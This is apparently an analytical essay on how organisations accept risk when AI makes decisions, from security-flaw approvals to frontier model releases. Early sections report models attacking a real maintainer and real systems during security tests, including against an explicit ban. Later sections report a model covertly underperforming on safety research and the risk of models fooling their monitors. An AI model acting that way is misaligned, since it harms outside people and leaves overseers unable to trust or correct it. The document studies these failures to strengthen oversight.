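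The institute then investigated whether the model had mistaken a real person for part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the task in a simulation from a point just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real outsider. In some replays the model carried on with the task, and in others the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

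After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But its attack rate did not fall, and it still attacked in every replay with all 16 additions. An organisation that only questioned the model would have concluded that it was careful.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and behaviour when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was in a safety test, so it might be less careful in ordinary work.

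Anthropic's replays of a cyberattack suggest that a model is more likely to reconsider a risk before it acts than afterwards. *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that an explicit warning about harm to real people, given before the attack began, cut the share of replays in which Mythos 5 started it from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers inserted clear evidence that the people were real. Anthropic called this "momentum", because the model's own progress notes described the plan as already settled. Companies should probably not rely on a model to reconsider a risk partway through a task.

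Models also differ greatly. In the same replays, three other models started the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

A separate assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026 covers four earlier incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic first explained that the models had attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and they were reckless about possible harm.

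One of its experiments shows the bias clearly. Anthropic took the computer outputs that Mythos 5 had seen during its incident and showed each one separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies were much more likely to treat an output as a sign of a real system than the original had been during its task. A model's estimate of a risk can therefore depend on whether a high estimate would get in the way of its work. Anthropic also found that a second model checking Mythos 5's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident, because it too accepted the reasoning.

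The problem persists in newer models. In a simulated copy of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. The newer two did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so their rate with real targets could be lower. Progress also varies between companies. In September 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

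All these exercises asked a model to break into something with its normal safeguards off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A company therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often a model would wrongly approve a leaking tank. But they are a reason to test the model on the whole job, because a model that gives cautious answers about a release may behave differently when its task is to get the release out by Friday.

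### Whether written criteria make the attitude irrelevant

A model's own attitude to risk doesn't matter when the organisation sets a clear limit on which risks to accept. A bank clerk who loves gambling still can't lend £6,000 under a £5,000 limit. An ordinary program, which has no attitude to risk, can apply the same rule.

The incidents are a partial test of more capable systems with more freedom. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four cases specified which systems were part of the exercise. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed. The model went ahead much less often when Anthropic replayed parts of the case with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its behaviour had depended partly on a gap in the criteria.

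When Järviniemi and colleagues explicitly told Mythos 5 not to attack, on top of the 16 other pieces of information, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. That is far better than attacking every time, but 12% is a high failure rate for an explicit ban, and with so few replays the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The ban was in a summary of the model's earlier work, and other statements in that summary contradicted it. A ban in the original instructions might work better.

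An organisation could also train a model to have the attitude to risk it wants. Buchanan and Foster gave one open model extra training towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices between assets matched the targets closely. The trustees with the £150,000 limit might do something similar. But choosing between two assets is a single, clearly described decision, and the experiment does not show that the attitude would last through ten hours of work on a difficult task.

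Criteria also can't cover every case because, as Buchanan and Foster point out, nobody can specify in advance how to make every trade-off a model will meet. Suppose the hospital has two rules, to repair critical flaws promptly and to avoid unnecessary interruptions to patient care. Somebody then finds a critical flaw, and the repair would take the patient records offline for four hours. The rules conflict, and the words "promptly" and "unnecessary" don't settle which should take priority. If the model decides, it has to use some attitude to risk, and its decision may depend on whether the report describes a 1% chance of losing the records or a 99% chance of keeping them.

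Clear rules settle the easy cases, so the ones left to a model are often close, and reordering the options or changing the wording can reverse its answer. Suppose that written rules settle 17,100 of a company's 18,000 approvals a year and leave 900 to a model. If rewording would change the answer in a third of those, 300 approvals a year depend on how someone described the risk. The real share could be much higher or lower. None of these experiments gave a model a clear policy and then made it vaguer, so they can't show how quickly a model falls back on its own attitude to risk as the policy becomes less clear.

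Adding a rule that patient safety always comes first wouldn't settle the hospital's choice, because both options can endanger patients. A stolen database can hurt them, and so can four hours in which a doctor can't look up an allergy.

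## Whether catastrophic risks need a different answer

If a company's software wrongly approves a photo sticker, users complain, the company withdraws the sticker and its engineers correct the rule. The case for automating approvals relies heavily on companies being able to survive such mistakes and learn from them. That reasoning applies less clearly to a mistake that could kill a million people.

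A company that releases an advanced AI model may be running a risk of that size. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its models' most dangerous abilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One danger it covers is a model that helps someone with only basic training make a known biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers similar dangers, and also the possibility that AI systems inside a company sabotage its work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

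### No record to check against

Britain could count its deaths from gas, but nobody has a record of people using AI to help start an epidemic. OpenAI acknowledges that it may need safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

An audit can't fill the gap. A clean sample puts the error rate below roughly three divided by the number of cases, so showing that a system wrongly accepts fewer than one risk in 100,000 would take

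3 / (1/100,000) = 300,000

cases without a single mistake. A company with 18,000 automated approvals a year would need nearly 17 years to collect them, even if experts checked every one. A developer that released a new model every week would need almost 5,800 years, and its early models would tell it very little about its latest.

Other industries have even stricter limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen at most once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with test flights alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop.

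Engineers deal with this by calculating the chance of an accident from the chances that parts of the system will fail. In nuclear power, they work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and forwards from each failure to its possible results. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each of which fails to start one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a million. But if one in ten of the first pump's failures comes from a power cut that also stops the second, both fail about one time in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

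Researchers are adapting these methods to AI, for example by dividing a cyberattack into steps and estimating how much a model would help with each. But they don't have long records of how often each safeguard fails, like those that exist for pumps, and the safeguards may fail together. A trick that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon may also fool the monitor that reads its answers, particularly if the monitor is a copy of the model. Where data are missing, companies may have to rely on expert judgement, and Ziosi and colleagues think its limits for this purpose need more study.

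AI developers therefore mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, as a substitute for measuring the risk. A company may know that its model can help to make a weapon without knowing how many people want to make one, or how many of them would get past its safeguards. So even software that compares test scores with these thresholds perfectly is not checking whether the risk is within a limit.

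Some of these comparisons are also becoming harder to make. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage.

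### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy for good. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what somebody has already done with it. One of OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track most closely is that people would feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it.

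When a mistake is permanent, it can be worth waiting even if the risk is within the limit. Suppose that a model would bring benefits worth 30 in its first year, and has a 2% chance of causing a harm worth 1,000. Releasing it today is worth

30 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 10

on average, so a rule that approves anything with a positive total would approve it. Now suppose that three more months of testing would catch three quarters of the dangerous cases. The company loses a quarter of the benefit, which leaves 22.5, and releases the model unless the tests find a problem, which happens 1.5% of the time. The chance of the harm falls to 0.5%, so waiting is worth

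0.985 × 22.5 − 0.005 × 1,000 ≈ 17

The rule would have approved the worse option because it only asked whether the release was acceptable, not whether the company would know more in three months. With a photo sticker this hardly matters, since the company can release it, see what happens and withdraw it. (Waiting is only useful if somebody runs the tests. Three idle months would just cost the company 7.5.)

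Permanent harm also weakens the argument that somebody must answer for the outcome. No company could compensate the families of a million people killed, and dismissing its chief executive would be a trivial response. In the worst case, nobody would be left to ask for an explanation. The prospect of blame may still make a chief executive more careful beforehand. Permanent harm doesn't weaken the argument from authority, which is that some risks are not one's own to accept.

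### People who did not choose the risk

A disease made with a chatbot could infect people who have never used one. People who live beside a chemical plant know where it is and can complain to a regulator that has set limits for it. In US aviation, the regulator decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen, whereas AI developers have largely written their own thresholds. Before the US military accepts a serious risk, a representative of the soldiers must agree, but the people exposed to AI risks have no such representative.

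Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to set thresholds with input from the public or from panels of people with different interests. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably govern all the leading developers and judge whether their arguments for safety are good enough.

Competition makes it harder to say who accepted what. Developers increasingly argue from *marginal risk*, the extra risk that a model adds to what is already there. The argument is sometimes fair, because withholding a model achieves little if a rival already offers an equally dangerous one. But the baseline moves. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, ten releases multiply the risk by

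1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

although no company ever accepted an increase of more than 10%. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It may do so only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These are sensible conditions, but OpenAI would be judging for itself whether it had met the one about overall risk.

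### When the harm is too large to multiply

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that combining severity with likelihood stops working if a release has even a negligible chance of ending humanity, because the severity then seems infinite.

If a catastrophe is counted as an infinite loss, the risk score is infinite whether its probability is one in ten or one in ten billion, so a reckless release scores the same as a very careful one. Refusing to release anything also gets an infinite score if the delay has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, perhaps because a less careful rival gets ahead.

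Feakins and colleagues suggest using the ALARP principle, which would let a company release the model once the cost of further safeguards was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This directs attention to particular safeguards and what they achieve, but it doesn't solve the problem of an infinite loss. If the loss is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to even a tiny reduction in its probability, so the company could never stop adding safeguards. Somebody first has to put a finite value on the loss or decide that very small chances don't count.

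Suppose the company uses HSE's 2001 figure of about £1 million for preventing a death. The deaths of eight billion people then count as a loss of £8,000 trillion. A safeguard that removes a one in ten million chance of this is worth £800 million, so a company might reasonably refuse to spend £100 billion on it. If the chance is one in 1,000, the same safeguard is worth £8 trillion and the company should certainly buy it. So the decision depends on a probability that nobody can measure to within a factor of 10,000. (The sum also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.)

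ALARP also can't justify a risk in HSE's unacceptable region. The probability limit for an accident that could kill billions should presumably be far lower than HSE's limit for one that kills 50, and someone with the authority to set it has to do so.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that AI researchers build safety cases mostly around tests of a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because it passed its test flights. Their point seems especially important for harms with no historical record, since evidence about how a company built a model may be better than a short run of uneventful tests.

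They also warn against "paper safety", in which the safety case only rubber-stamps a decision. Language models could make this worse, because they can write a fluent one in minutes. Ziosi and colleagues doubt whether safety cases suit AI at all. Engineers developed them for mature technology, and a list of known dangers can't rule out unknown ones.

### From separate risks to one decision

A company can restrict particular uses of a model, but in the end it has to decide whether to release the model as a whole. Suppose that a model has a 0.4% chance of causing severe harm in each of four areas, and that the limit for each area is 0.5%. It passes all four comparisons. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one severe harm is

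1 − 0.996^4 ≈ 1.6%

A company that sets limits only for individual areas can't tell whether 1.6% is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers' frameworks mostly accept or reject risks one at a time, and often omit or only imply how to combine them.

Older industries have methods for this. One is to weight the risks and add them up. Another allows a new risk if the company has reduced other risks by at least as much. Both are difficult to apply to AI because the harms are so different. A model might help criminals steal money, help a terrorist make a weapon, gradually erode people's trust in what they read, and discriminate against job applicants. Nobody has agreed on a common unit for these harms, and some are hard to put a number on.

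Offsetting one risk against another can also be unfair. Suppose a model makes banks much safer from hackers but also makes a man-made epidemic slightly more likely. The total risk might go down, but the banks' customers get most of the benefit while everyone is exposed to the added risk of an epidemic.

Treating the four risks as separate also hides how they affect each other. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a model that is skilled at hacking and can work alone for a long time. Such a model might get past the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. A low score for biological weapons would be much less reliable if it depended on that monitoring.

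It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to block a model. A veto seems right for catastrophic harms, since no improvement in banking makes up for an epidemic. But a veto would not stop the model with four risks of 0.4%, because none of those risks is over its limit.

Anthropic's policy requires its regular Risk Reports to include an overall assessment and to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but the policy sets no formula for reaching the overall answer. If Anthropic gave this job to a machine, the machine would have to decide how much weight to give each risk and benefit.

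### Who decides on a release

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, people make the final decision. Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with developing or releasing models. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If marginal risk is a major part of the argument for going ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

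Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In the current version, the firmest promises to delay apply if Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or if all its competitors at that level can show strong safety measures. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

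At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. This framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a further document on its legal duties in California and the EU, it described the framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses safety cases for some risks.

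Much of the work leading up to these decisions is automated. Every model that OpenAI's framework covers goes through automated tests, and certain scores, fixed in advance, suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, check whether the automated results are right. If a model stays below the fixed scores, the advisory group may recommend no further action. The group still reads the results, but a faulty automated test could mean that nobody looks more closely.

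Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also expects that AI systems might do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments once AI can automate research. Neither company's framework gives a figure for how much of the assessment AI does.

### When AI assesses AI

A company that assesses its own product has a conflict of interest, because it makes money if it finds the product safe. Using one AI system to assess another doesn't remove that conflict and may add others.

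A model may prefer work like its own. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks did not involve deciding whether to release a model. But if a company asked a model to choose between the model's own safety analysis and a more worrying one by a human expert, the model might choose its own because of this preference rather than because the analysis was better.

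A model may also miss the same errors as the system it is checking, like the second model that would have accepted Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning. This can happen without bad intent, and using another company's model might not help much if both learned from similar text.

The most serious possibility is that a model distorts the evidence. OpenAI's framework covers the danger that a model could deliberately do badly in tests of its abilities or collude with the models that oversee it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Under Anthropic's policy, when AI does much of the analysis, people should consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

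Such manipulation could make the chief executive's signature almost useless. She might read the whole report, ask good questions and reach a sensible conclusion from results that a model had altered. Human sign-off protects against a bad conclusion only if the person signing has some evidence that doesn't come from the system being assessed.

Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports must have no financial interest in the company, no close personal relationship with anyone who works there, and reasons to be candid. The policy requires a full outside review if a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's own models would be poor reviewers under any similar standard of independence. They can still search for problems, because a person can check a flaw that a model finds, although it is much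 harder to check a model's report that it found nothing.

### Keeping AI out of nuclear command

Carroll proposes AI agents that would fetch security assessments from other agencies' files and pass on news of weaknesses. She wants the US government to permanently exclude nuclear command and control systems, which are on her "no list" along with nuclear submarines and the next generation of fighter aircraft.

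The agents would only collect and deliver information and would not accept any risk, so this exclusion goes further than the view that a person must make the final decision. Carroll worries most that an agent with access to information about weaknesses across the government would be a valuable target for an enemy. Besides the trial on unimportant systems, she suggests safeguards such as hiding the names of systems and units.

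A successful trial on payroll systems would be weak evidence about nuclear command. If the agent handled 1,000 payroll assessments without a mistake, the government could be fairly confident that its error rate was below 0.3%. That may be good enough for payroll, but even a rate of 0.25% would be alarming if a single error could expose a weakness in the control of nuclear weapons. If the agent is permanently excluded from nuclear command, the government doesn't have to decide how many error-free assessments would be enough, but people may be slower to notice a new flaw in those systems.

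### The case for machine speed

One could argue that machines are needed most where the stakes are highest, because a cyberattack can spread through a power grid before a committee can meet. Carroll cites an estimate that Russia's cyber and physical attacks on Ukraine's grid caused five weeks of blackout in total, and she credits Ukraine's ability to keep fighting to the rapid adoption of commercial technology. She argues that when users can update software in the field, fixing its flaws later can be less risky than going without it.

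Waiting is also a decision to accept a risk, though usually nobody signs off on it. The US Congress has begun to change this for the military with a defence law for 2026 that requires deadlines for approving software and written reasons when an approval is late.

Consistency may also matter more for catastrophic risks. If ten companies can each release a dangerous model, everyone's safety depends on the least careful of them, so a common standard would be very valuable. But a regulator can set that standard, as in aviation. Having one AI system apply it everywhere would add the danger that the system repeats the same mistake at every company.

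The argument from speed is stronger, but it mostly supports letting machines stop things. If an automatic system shuts down a nuclear reactor because of a false alarm, the operator loses some electricity and can restart it. If a monitor wrongly suspends an AI model, customers are annoyed for a day. The harm from wrongly going ahead may be permanent. But stopping is not always safe, since cutting off a city's power in winter can kill people.

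Sometimes both acting and waiting could be disastrous and there is no time to ask anyone, as when missiles are on their way. People have to decide in advance what a machine may do in such cases, and accept that it may face a situation they never imagined. Releasing an AI model is rarely that urgent, so a company can have machines search for dangers continuously and still give its directors a week to decide.

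## Arrangements that keep acceptance with accountable people

Suppose a bank runs the program that releases its largest payments on one computer in a locked room, with no connection to any network. In March somebody discovers a serious flaw in the program. An AI system gives it a score of only 6.8, which CVSS classes as "medium", because an attacker would have to physically touch the machine. The bank's rule is that flaws below 7 can wait for the yearly upgrade, so its software accepts the risk without anyone reviewing it. In June the bank connects the computer to its network so that branches can send it payments. An attacker can now exploit the same flaw over the network, which raises its score to 9.8, or "critical", but nobody scores it again.

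The bank made no obvious mistake in March. The score was right, and waiting for the upgrade was a reasonable way to deal with a flaw that only a burglar could use. A more accurate AI or a careful human reviewer would have given the same answer. The bank needs something that ends the acceptance when the reasons for it disappear and, if that fails, somebody who has to answer for the risk.

### Acceptances that lapse

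The software could record the reasons along with the decision. The entry would read "accepted while the computer has no network connection" instead of "medium, accepted". Anyone who wanted to connect the computer would have to file a request, and the software that handles requests would look up every acceptance that depends on the isolation. It would cancel this one and send the flaw to a person before the computer was connected.

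Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, similarly recommend that a company that relies on AI models in dangerous work review its safety case when monitoring finds a problem, when it retrains the model, or when a change in its operations undermines its original assumptions.

A condition only works if somebody thought of it when the risk was accepted. An expiry date also covers changes that nobody foresaw, but it catches them more slowly. If each acceptance lasts 90 days, the one from 1 March comes up for renewal on 30 May. The computer is still isolated then, so the bank renews the acceptance until 28 August. If the bank then connects the computer on 10 June, the flaw stays exposed for 79 days before the next review.

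Expiry dates also create a lot of work. A bank with 3,000 accepted flaws would have about 12,000 renewals a year. At five minutes each, they would take roughly 1,000 hours. People who spend their days on this will probably start renewing everything.

Automation helps here because an AI system could rescore all 3,000 flaws every night. On the night of 10 June it would give this one 9.8. The rule covers only scores below 7, so the acceptance would end without anyone having to remember it. But the score depends on the bank's inventory. If the inventory still lists the computer as isolated, the system will keep giving the flaw 6.8, and the acceptance will continue even though the flaw now exposes the bank to theft.

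Regulators have noticed the problem but haven't measured how much these remedies help. In October 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and bad practice in firms' use of AI. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the bad examples included firms that had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed.

### Decisions that stay with people

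Most organisations that automate approvals keep some decisions for people. The simplest method is to set a score limit, such as barring software from accepting any flaw rated 7 or more, but that would not have helped the bank in March. The bank could instead base the rule on what the program does, and bar software from accepting any flaw in a program that releases payments over £1 million, because it may never get the money back. A person would then have looked at the flaw in March. They would probably have accepted it too, but they might also have asked what would happen if the computer ever went online.

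A rule based on the score has another weakness, which is that the AI decides which cases a person sees. Di Francesco and colleagues provide a worked example with real test results and assumed costs. They trained a model to find defects in X-ray images of welds, and compared three ways of using it. An inspector can check every image, the model can decide alone, or the inspector can check only the welds in which the model sees one of the two more serious defects. The table gives the expected cost per image, including repairs and the average cost of failures:

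| True state of the weld | Inspector checks everything | Model decides alone | Inspector checks what the model calls serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Not welded right through | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Sending only the serious cases to the inspector is cheapest for sound welds, because it avoids the £350 inspection for nearly all of them and the most expensive needless repairs, those for supposed cracks and incomplete welds. But for welds with any kind of defect, it costs more than having the inspector check everything. In the test, the model classed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound, so the inspector would never see them under this arrangement.

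On the paper's assumptions, a crack that nobody repairs costs about £48,750 on average. The analysis puts the chance of missing one at 3 in 68 rather than 2 in 64, to allow for the small test. Missed cracks therefore add

3/68 × £48,750 ≈ £2,150

to the average cost of each cracked weld, far more than the £350 inspection. If the three defects are equally common, the mixed arrangement is the best of the three only when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. (The calculation assumes an inspector who never makes mistakes, which is unrealistic and favours checking everything.)

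A company that wants people to decide severe cases should, where it can, identify those cases by something the model doesn't estimate. For example, it could have an inspector check every weld on a tank above a village, however the model rates the image. The drawback is that the inspector will spend most of his time on sound welds.

#### ALARP for the model itself

The weld example is part of a broader proposal by Di Francesco and colleagues, who define *model risk* as the expected harm from a model's wrong or misused outputs. They argue that companies should keep it as low as reasonably practicable, like any other risk. They compare the model with existing practice, which also carries risks, so a company can't reject a model just because it sometimes fails, or adopt one just because its average accuracy is high. It has to work out which decisions the model's outputs would change and the consequences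 of each kind of mistake.

The proposal also gives a way to decide how much testing is enough. More testing is useful only if the results might lead the company to use the model differently. By the paper's calculation, perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth at most £5,107 for 100 welds that don't go all the way through the metal. If the tests cost more than that, the company should stop testing and record why it considers the remaining risk tolerable.

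This stopping point seems too early for British safety law. In the paper, the model's risk counts as low enough once further testing costs more than it gains, but HSE's test requires a company to keep spending until the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the gain. At a ratio of three to one, the company would have to pay up to about £15,000 for the tests. People at HSE helped write the paper, but it is a research proposal with one example, so it provides no evidence about how companies fare when they follow it.

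#### New and uncertain cases

A company can also have its software refer a case to a person when the case is unfamiliar or the model's confidence is low. This protects against applying a rule to cases its authors never meant it to cover. It would not have caught the bank's flaw, because the AI's confidence in its March score was justifiably high.

The people who receive such cases need the power to refuse them. Microsoft has a committee that reviews sensitive uses of its AI. *Aether Committee Microsoft*, a page on the website of Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientist, reports that the committee's reviews led Microsoft to turn down some customers' projects and limit others. This is better evidence than a policy document because it shows that escalation sometimes changes the outcome, but it doesn't show how many dangerous projects the committee never saw.

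National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found some financial firms had started using AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. When risks appeared, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge a decision, and adding one later left gaps in accountability.

The main drawback of escalation is delay. If 5% of 18,000 cases a year go to a person and each takes two hours, the company needs 1,800 hours of review, or about one full-time reviewer. If the share rises to 20%, the company needs four. If it doesn't hire them, a long queue will form and a manager will probably want to raise the threshold.

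The FCA may soon have to decide how far to automate its own supervision of firms. In July 2026 it published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that Sheldon Mills led. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) describes the review's five levels of automation. A person can use AI as a tool, work alongside it, take its advice, authorise the actions it prepares, or only watch the results while it acts within agreed limits. The review recommends that the FCA develop AI for this work up to the fourth level but not the fifth, so human supervisors would remain responsible for key decisions. The FCA's board decides which recommendations to adopt.

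### Separate teams and independent scores

A team that wants to launch a product has a reason to find its risks tolerable, and if it also writes the criteria, it can write them to fit the product. Banks therefore have a separate risk department, often called the "second line", which sets limits and challenges the business teams. In the June decision, the payments team wanted the connection and had a deadline. A risk department with the power to refuse might have asked which flaws had been accepted on the assumption that the computer would be offline.

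Banks have taken this further since the 2008 financial crisis. A British review of the crisis, which Di Francesco and colleagues quote, found that mathematical sophistication "ended up not containing risk, but providing false assurance". British rules now require banks to keep a list of all their models and to have an independent team challenge how the business develops and uses them. Each bank's board is accountable for its models. According to the paper, such rules have deeply changed how banks build models, though it gives no figures on whether they have prevented losses.

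The separation can slow the use of AI. Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants in meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025 said cautious risk departments may delay it. They disagreed about whether so much caution was right. Part of the delay came from a shortage of people who understand the technology, which more hiring might fix, and part came from wanting to prove to regulators that everything complied.

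Separating the teams doesn't help much if the second team reads the first team's score and agrees with it. Having reviewers score some cases before they see the AI's answer works better. Suppose a reviewer and an AI each have to accept or refuse the same 1,000 cases, and each gets 10% wrong. The AI makes 100 mistakes. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she will repeat only 10 of those 100. If she sees the AI's answers first, she might go along with 60 of its mistakes.

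She will also wrongly disagree with the AI on 90 of the 900 cases it got right. So 180 cases need a third opinion, and the company has paid for a full human assessment of all 1,000. For most companies, this arrangement makes sense only for a sample of cases or for the decisions they have reserved for people. One of the experiments described earlier gives the arrangement some indirect support, because people tended to adopt an AI's wrong answers only if they had seen them.

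Independent scoring protects against automation bias, but not against errors in the information that the reviewer and the AI share. In March, both would have scored the bank's flaw 6.8. If the bank asked for new scores in July but gave the old inventory to both, they would agree on 6.8 again, and the bank might take their agreement as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### Records and the power to stop

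In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies should treat advanced AI models as possible insider threats. A bank doesn't let even an honest, competent employee with access to the vault keep the only record of what went in and out. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quotes Nadella as writing that "we need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that could recommend a payment but not approve it.

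One of the seven principles in NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) is that every meaningful action should leave evidence that people can read and nobody can easily alter, so that a company can work out what happened without relying on the model's own account. Another is that a model must not control the evidence that others use to judge it. Such evidence would have been useful in the incidents described earlier, in which Anthropic at first relied too much on its models' stated beliefs about why they had attacked real systems.

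For the bank's flaw, an outside investigator would need the AI's answers to the CVSS questions, the inventory entry behind them, the model version, the exact wording of the rule that day and the name of whoever was responsible for it. The record must include the answers themselves because the model may answer differently if the investigator runs it again. The investigator could then see that the acceptance depended on the computer being isolated. If the record contained only "medium, accepted", the bank could argue about whether the AI had made a mistake.

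Good records cost money to store and protect, and a complete list of a bank's unrepaired flaws would be very useful to a thief. Records by themselves prevent harm only if people are more careful because they know somebody may read them.

#### The emergency brake

Nadella also called for an "emergency brake", as Mijares Torres reported, so that somebody with the authority can stop a model at any moment, even halfway through a job. Some risks are acceptable only with such a brake. If the bank lets an AI agent send payments, the person who accepted that risk may later learn something that changes her mind, and she can't act on it without a way to stop the agent.

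A person who can stop an AI agent still has to notice that something is wrong. If the agent sends 100 payments a minute and she needs ten minutes to notice and act, 1,000 payments will have gone out. For actions that nobody can undo, a limit on how much the agent may do before it has to wait is probably more useful than the ability to stop it. Stopping can also do damage if the agent has taken money from one account and not yet put it into another, so engineers have to build in points where it is safe to stop.

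Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, relies partly on the models themselves. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), a model should respond to a request in proportion to the likely harm, considering how severe it would be and whether it could be reversed. But some limits are absolute, and neither the business running the model nor its users can remove them. Models must also stay within the scope people have given them and respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* adds that any breach of the code counts as failing the task, even if the model breaks a rule to finish its work.

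This resembles the arrangement in which software handles ordinary cases and people keep the serious ones, except that the model has to identify the serious ones. It is too early to know whether it works. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft wanted feedback on its principles and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Models from other developers have sometimes broken explicit rules in tests, as Mythos 5 did in some of its replays. Nadella therefore seems right to want the access limits and the brake outside the model, where they don't depend on its cooperation.

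Someone must also be able to stop the system. FedScoop's opinion article *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that a reviewer may lack the information, time or support to challenge a system, and that what matters is who has the power to suspend it and to accept responsibility when it fails.

### Named owners and the Senior Managers Regime

Software can keep applying a rule for years after the person who wrote it has left. To prevent this, the bank can give every acceptance rule a named owner and set the software to apply only rules that have one. The owner of the rule "flaws below 7 can wait" would get a regular report of how many flaws were accepted under it and in which systems. When the owner left, a successor would have to sign for the rule or withdraw it. This wouldn't necessarily have caught the flaw, but an owner who had to read the list of affected systems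 might have noticed the one that releases the bank's largest payments.

British financial firms already do something similar under the Senior Managers Regime, which requires them to allocate responsibility for their regulated activities to particular individuals. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent rule breaches in their part of the business. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* points out that the regime has always allowed delegation and outsourcing, provided that somebody remains clearly accountable and oversees the work. By contrast, NIST's rule for federal agencies requires the official to make each acceptance decision personally.

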